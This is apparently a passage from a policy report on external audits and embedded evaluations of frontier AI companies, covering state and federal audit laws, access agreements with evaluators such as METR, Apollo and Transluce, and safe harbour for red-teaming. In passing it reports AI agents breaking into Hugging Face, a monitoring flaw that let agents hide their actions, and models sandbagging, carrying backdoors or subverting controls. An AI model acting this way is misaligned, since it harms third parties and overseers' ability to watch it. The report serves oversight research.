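The penalty for refusing an audit may also be too low. The maximum for a first violation is about 0.17% of this company's annual revenue. If a thorough audit cost more than $1 million, a company that cared only about money would skip the first one. In practice, a company would presumably also consider the embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit.

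### California and Australia

California has started by recognising auditors. Its legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Newsom signed it in September. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, the law directs the state to set up a system for qualifying and designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models.

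A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 distinguished audits that check whether a model complies with state law from audits that assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind would address the weakness in the Illinois law, because the company would not be setting its own standard. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law "landmark" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law creates a system for designating auditors but doesn't by itself oblige anyone to hire one. It seems likely to matter most if customers or insurers start asking for an assessment from a designated body, or if a later law requires one.

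In 2025, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, a bill that proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. This would make it easier to identify them and to complain about their conduct.

Australia may go further. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reported on 11 November that proposed "AI Standards legislation" would require frontier companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Parliament had not passed the legislation. The article quotes no bill text and doesn't identify who would choose the evaluators or what would happen after a bad result. It also dates the EU's power to evaluate models to August 2025, a year too early, so its account of the Australian plan should be treated as unconfirmed. If the evaluators were government staff, the proposal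 would be closer to government review than to private audits.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to invite comments before any bill was formally introduced. The draft would have made companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an IVO licensed by CAISI to check whether they followed their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough.

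Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits would have taken place every six months, with full access to company records, personnel and systems. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, about ten times the budget that the Associated Press reported for the office. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to what one critic called an "aggressive auditing regime".

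The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so the sponsors split it up. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

Unlike the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates two tiers of developer and reserves the licensed auditors for the higher tier.

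| | June draft | July bill: large developers | July bill: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| How often | Every six months | Every year | At least every six months, plus the annual audit |
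| Who audits | An IVO licensed by CAISI | Any qualified outsider | An IVO licensed by a new Commerce Department official, plus the annual auditor |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the framework and its adequacy | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, plus compliance |
| Access | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems |
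| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Effect on state law | Blocks laws on AI model development for three years | Blocks laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date | The same |

Under the June draft, the company in the biology example would have needed a licensed auditor twice a year. Under the July bill, it would need only an annual compliance audit, and only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with revenue of $60 million and $2 billion of spending over the same period would also need that audit, but would be exempt under the Illinois rules and the June draft. Covering such start-ups is an improvement, because a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much money.

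The daily penalties are much heavier than those in Illinois. A company that refused its annual audit for a full year could owe up to $365 million, which few companies would treat as a business expense.

### What a licensed verifier would do

Under the July bill, the verifier judges whether the largest developers' safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This gives the verifier a standard beyond the company's own promises, but it could be quite permissive.

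Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading of the standard, the model passes. Many people would not accept that risk, particularly if the company's customers got most of the benefits and strangers suffered most of the harm. The verifier would also have no reliable way to estimate the 1%. Commerce Department rules could narrow the standard, but as written it leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement.

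The process after each assessment is more precise. If the verifier delivered a report to the company and the government on 1 March, the following would happen:

1. By 15 March, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about each recommended fix.
2. Within seven days of that reply, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate.
3. By 31 March, the company sends the government a summary of the findings together with that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

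Officials could ask for the unredacted report and overrule excessive redactions, a clear advantage over Illinois. They could also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident. The verifier would have to issue a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier approval no longer held. These provisions follow the advice of Brundage and colleagues that audits should respond to events. The public would see the original findings but might not learn how the company had responded, because the bill does not require anyone to publish the response or the verifier's opinion of it.

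### Doubts about the office and the effect on state law

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and grant and revoke verifiers' licences. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill gives the office many duties but does little to create it. The bill establishes the post in one sentence of its definitions. Unlike the June draft, it authorises no general budget, and its only fees cover the cost of registering developers.

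The largest developers' duty to hire a licensed verifier could be delayed, because it begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the first licence came on 1 December 2027, the duty would begin on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin, though the annual compliance audit would still apply.

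The bill could stop states from enforcing their own framework rules up to a year before the federal ones apply. Companies would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor, but the section on state law contains no such delay. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill's wording is not entirely clear, since it bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" and a state might argue that its existing law is not new. Congress could avoid the problem by postponing the block until the federal duties take effect.

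Lau and colleagues cite a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would widen the duty to report safety incidents. It would also require new disclosures and audits covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The report gives no new audit frequency, licensing rules or penalties, so the July figures may not be in the new version.

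The change to state law would greatly affect Illinois, whose act lets a company comply by following a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits and incident reporting, if the state designates that law. Under the November version, one federal audit might therefore satisfy both governments, and Illinois would keep the power to require more. Under the July bill, Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement.

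In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Like the review bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass by the end of this Congress.

### Does an audit matter if nobody has to fix anything?

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires a company to carry out an auditor's recommendations. A company could hire a competent firm, open its records, publish an unflattering report and change nothing. The audit might even make matters worse if customers knew it had taken place and assumed the company had passed. Brundage and colleagues worry about auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise", which could happen if companies must be audited but don't have to fix the problems auditors find.

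Supporters can reply that an audit helps others use the powers they already have. The Illinois Attorney General can already penalise a company for breaking its framework, but he would struggle to discover the breach in the biology example without help from someone who had read the trial records. A signed report also makes it hard for directors to claim later that they didn't know. And there is a good reason not to let private auditors order fixes. A firm that could stop a product would have something close to public authority, without the public accountability that should come with it.

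The FRONTIER Act adds stronger consequences for the most serious findings. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and after a full finding could issue renewable orders of up to 90 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. The company would get a hearing and could challenge a final order in court. This process would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly answer the complaints about June's secretive order against Anthropic, although an administration could still claim that an export order had another purpose.

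The risk of losing its licence gives the verifier a reason to be frank. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This threat matters because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. But a verifier might recommend dozens of fixes to protect its licence, which would make the two or three urgent ones harder to see.

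These replies are fairly convincing when a company has clearly broken a promise or when there is an emergency, but they are much weaker for the problems in between. Suppose a verifier finds that a company's filter fails too often, but disaster isn't imminent and the company's framework never promised a better filter. The company can meet every deadline without improving the filter. It can reply that it disagrees, the verifier can call that reply inadequate, and the company can send both documents to the government on time.

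As a possible remedy, the July bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could let her order a fix when a verifier has judged a company's response inadequate. A public official would then decide, using the private auditor's evidence, and the company could argue its case before her. But the phrase appears among the licensing rules and might refer only to corrections by the verifiers, so Congress would do better to give her the power explicitly.

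## Does voluntary access hold when a company has reason to refuse it?

Illinois won't require audits until 2028 and Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, so in December 2026 a private evaluator still gets access to an American AI company only if the company agrees. A company has reason to refuse because its secrets could leak, a bad finding could delay a launch, and a written finding could be used in a lawsuit like California's. Companies have nevertheless shown outsiders far more in 2026 than they did three years ago, but they have mostly kept control over what evaluators examine and how much of the evidence the public sees.

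### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Nine more companies made the same commitments over the following year. The pledge didn't specify how long the experts would have, what they could see or whether they could publish anything, so a company could keep the pledge by inviting a few consultants for a week.

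In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against a rubric for the eight commitments, giving credit only for what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was about 52%, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft. A company that did good work in private would have scored badly, so the study partly measures openness. But most outsiders have only public evidence for judging whether a company has kept its commitments.

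At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a further set of commitments, which were firmer about publishing documents than about giving outsiders access. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, lists published policies from at least eight of the signatories. On outside testing, the companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google DeepMind, one of the signatories, told Time magazine in 2025 that it had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

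METR's early access to models was limited. In early 2023, when it was still part of another non-profit, it tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the release. It couldn't train the model further, and it never saw the final version. In 2024, METR asked people not to describe this work, or its similar work on Anthropic's Claude, as an audit. Both were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It didn't want people to think that it officially oversaw the companies and would raise the alarm if it saw something frightening. Its staff thought the companies' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's own limited capacity.

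Access had improved by October 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR still didn't think its methods would catch a company trying to game the review.

### Four companies open their internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a more ambitious pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to assess the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, including models that the public can't buy. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Each also shared private information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the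 pace of progress.

METR and the companies then handled publication like this:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could have the others removed or made anonymous.
3. METR wrote a single public report about the whole group, which no company had the right to approve.
4. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

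Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for a company's approval, so the third step was an improvement. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. Suppose five companies joined a pilot like this, METR found serious problems at two of them, and both left. The public report would cover only the other three, and its readers would think better of the industry than they should.

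METR acknowledges other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it had a "relatively high bar" for contesting them because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, but says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose.

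The pilot therefore shows that four large companies will open their internal models to outsiders when they can withdraw quietly and will not be ranked. That is more than sceptics might have predicted in 2024, but it is weak evidence of what the same companies would do if they expected a report to single them out. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### From the September pledges to contracts

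On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies signed the White House accord that month.

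The evaluators and the companies then had to agree on contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to their rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who can see why a training run went wrong can probably also see how to do a better one.

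Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

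OpenAI had not followed that practice in a pilot a few months earlier. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they had company escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time.

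### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

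METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic excludes the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

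Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. As written, these terms come close to what Amodei promised.

Few evaluators get such terms, however. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

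- At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- At the middle tier, an evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and the evaluator can object publicly.
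- At the top tier, an evaluator has employee-like access and similar publication rights to those of the middle tier. METR is the only one there.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. If SecureBio concluded that Anthropic had badly underestimated the danger of a biological attack, it would need Anthropic's permission before it could tell anyone. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report. It makes sense for a company to trust a new evaluator gradually, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

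Anthropic compares the top tier to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't decide to do without them.

### METR's report of 5 November

METR published an unwelcome report about Anthropic three weeks after the announcement. It had studied the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion even though Amodei had called, midway through the study, for the industry to slow down, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

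Anthropic did not let METR publish much of the reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

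Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, didn't dispute this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also said he shared many of METR's conclusions.

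That is a serious argument, but the public can't judge whether it justifies every cut without seeing what was removed. McCandlish says the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the redaction rules may differ. If the "narrow" categories include anything that might help a competitor train a model, METR's embedded reports could be just as hard to check.

### OpenAI's four assessors

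OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. It had signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two sides have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
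- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

Goodfire's work sounds more like consultancy than oversight. It may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as an outside check.

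According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding promise of 12 September, as the newsletter thezvi pointed out.

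Under its published terms, Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward OpenAI's models for subverting controls and that the models haven't tried to subvert them during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering.

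Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer worried about her manager's project therefore couldn't discuss it in any depth with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and many engineers would presumably keep quiet.

An attestation rule also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that one training run accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the training records. Otherwise, if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose,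 because people make mistakes in conversation and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. But it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that is hardest to find in a database, such as what a manager said when she saw a worrying result.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives that organisation's terms in similar detail. They compare with the other published terms as follows:

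| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records bearing on four claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests |
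| Conversations with employees | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Approved employees only | Approved researchers only |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything infeasible or insecure to share, or protected as intellectual property | Any further access that Transluce requests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information, and the attestation rule | Redactions of non-public information, and no results about internal-only models |
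| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks redactions were justified | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term in the table. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it couldn't tell the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers would still see them. Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot, and it expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

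### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Interviews and internal messages matter because evaluators can learn from them which questions they have failed to ask.

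Even the METR assessment is narrower than METR wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

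Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary if Altman had already promised employee-like access, "nobody had a good answer". These former employees are not neutral sources. thezvi reports that the ostensible reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was true, OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

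OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected "to deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learned. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

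The reply is partly fair, because the EU's AI Office is still asking experts how such evaluations should work, and OpenAI has put more outsiders inside the company than any law required. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's pledge and its programme. "Employee-like" is a fairly clear description, and Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to it than OpenAI's do. It's more likely that Altman made a broad promise while the Hugging Face attack was in the news, and that the people who had to protect OpenAI's secrets negotiated it down.

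### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of the other four companies appears to have announced an embedded programme by early December 2026. Google and Meta have gone further than the other two by giving METR access to internal models in the spring pilot. Meta also let Apollo test its Muse Spark model for sabotage and several forms of deception, according to a May entry in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

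Microsoft and xAI have CAISI agreements, but neither took part in the published METR pilot. Their absence doesn't show whether they refused, because METR may not have invited them and companies could withdraw without public notice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety in general, gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

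Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had the most contact with outside evaluators, are also the ones that have invited them to stay. That fits Gottheimer's worry about relying on "good actors", although four companies are too few to establish a pattern. The December deadline for hiring external auditors under the White House accord covers Google, Meta and xAI but not Microsoft.

### Testing without permission

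A researcher who can't get an invitation can still open an ordinary account and test the public version of a model. She chooses her own question, and no company redacts her findings. But to test a model's safeguards, she has to try to get around them, which the terms of service usually forbid. The company can close her account and could sue her for breach of contract. In the United States, she might also worry about laws against hacking and against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

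Account bans are a realistic concern. The image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its system would reproduce recognisable stills from films. A ban can stop a researcher from repeating a test or checking whether the company has fixed the problem, though she can still publish what she already has.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules on responsible disclosure, and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea. Because a company might approve only researchers it likes, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, or that suspended researchers could appeal.

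A safe harbour is difficult to apply because a good-faith researcher and a criminal may type exactly the same thing. If someone asks a model fifty times how to break into a water company's network, the operator can't tell from the text whether she is a researcher or a criminal. Letting the attempts continue is riskier than it was in 2024 because models are now much better at hacking. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would bring back some of the need for permission that the safe harbour was meant to remove. A researcher could instead register her test with an independent body before starting and show the registration if the company suspended her.

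A company's promise of safe harbour is also voluntary, and the company could withdraw it after an embarrassing result unless a contract or statute prevented it. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for this kind of research, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copyright rule it was reviewing. A statute could go further by making terms of service unenforceable against research that met specified conditions.

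A safe harbour would let a hundred people with no ties to the company attack the released model and report what they found, which would be a useful check on evaluators who need the company's goodwill. It would not give the evaluator in the biology example a version of the model with its refusals switched off, or access to any model before release.

### After a damaging report

At the two companies where anyone can observe it, evaluators have so far kept their access after criticizing the company. In May 2026, METR reviewed the chapter of an Anthropic risk report on the dangers of automating AI research. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It thought the staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR Opus 5.5 to test before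 its release in September, and in October it gave METR the best access any outside evaluator is known to have had.

OpenAI had a stronger reason to keep people out after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it invited METR and Redwood to investigate. The investigators planned two days on site and spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Their report appeared in August, METR published its criticisms of OpenAI's monitoring system in October, and OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR in November.

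This is real evidence for the voluntary approach. But METR and Redwood said they had edited the Hugging Face report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. If evaluators write with future access in mind, continued access is weaker evidence that the voluntary approach works. Anthropic and OpenAI also had unusual reasons to cooperate in 2026, when regulators, legislators and prospective shareholders were watching, and they may be less cooperative when that attention fades.

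A better test would be a report that seriously harmed the company, for example by delaying a flagship model or losing it a contract. If the company then invited the same evaluator back on equal or better terms, that would be strong evidence that voluntary access is enough. Smaller tests will come sooner. Transluce is due to finish its pilot in January, and OpenAI has said it intends to grant broader access for the next one. If Transluce's report is harsh and the next assessment is narrower or never happens, the case for a legal right of access will be much stronger. METR's planned repeat of its four-company pilot will be a similar test, provided METR names any company that drops out.

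Voluntary access can work only if refusals are visible. Transluce's promise to report which requests OpenAI declined is a good start, and other evaluators could ask for the same term. The state disclosure laws help only a little, because a company that reports using no outside evaluators doesn't have to say whether any asked for access.

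## How much access does a sound evaluation need, and what does it put at risk?

The evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have very different access, and nobody has settled how much is enough. The amount an evaluator needs depends on what she wants to conclude. An ordinary account and one successful attempt to get past a model's safeguards are enough to show that they can fail, but she needs much more to conclude that a model can't help with a cyberattack, because she has to rule out abilities that her tests might have missed.

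Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) started much of the current debate with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They objected that outside auditors of the leading models had mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs but not see its workings. They compared this to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Google had claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system than looking at its code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

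*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that such tests give concrete evidence of how the system behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, since the minimum for an informative audit can be too little for a rigorous one, but it is harder to say when an evaluator needs more access.

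### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator using the public product can find out what an ordinary user can get from the model. But when the model fails a dangerous task, she may struggle to tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. Limits on requests per account may also prevent her from running enough attempts for reliable statistics. Because this testing happens after release, the public will already have access to the model if she finds that it is dangerous.

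Testing a model without its safeguards lets an evaluator measure what the model can do separately from how well the safeguards work. A company can provide a "helpful-only" version, which it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose this version completes 30 out of 100 hacking tasks and the version meant for release completes three. The model is fairly capable, and the safeguards prevent about nine in ten of its successes. An evaluator who tested only the release version could easily conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

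If an evaluator can also read the model's chain of thought, she can start to work out why it failed. The model may have tried and got stuck, decided not to help, or deliberately given a wrong answer, which researchers call sandbagging. But models don't always write down everything that influences them, so reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence than reasoning that openly states it.

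Further training, or fine-tuning, lets her test what the model could do if someone else modified it. In the biology example, she might train the model on laboratory manuals and see whether more than 45% of the novices then passed. This matters most if the company plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, because outsiders could then do the same. It is also useful for a model that will stay on the company's servers, since training can bring out abilities that prompts alone didn't.

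Access to a model's internals, meaning its weights and activations (the temporary values it computes while processing an input), helps evaluators find dangers that no ordinary test would trigger. An evaluator who can see how small changes to an input affect the activations can search systematically for harmful inputs, while a black-box tester has to guess. She also has a better chance of finding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. She can look for signs of sandbagging too, though nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its activations.

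An evaluator can learn from documents and staff whether the company did what it claimed and whether its controls cover everything they should. Training records might show that the test questions had leaked into the training data, which would make a high score misleading. METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI is a good example of what an evaluator can find this way. According to Reuters, the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and another that could have let OpenAI's coding agents act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. Both flaws were in the software around the model, so questioning the model would have been a poor way to find them.

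When evaluators get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

### How a weak test misses a danger

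Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended practice network. She has a week, a basic set of tools and no permission to fine-tune, and with this weak elicitation the model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt. If *p* is the chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

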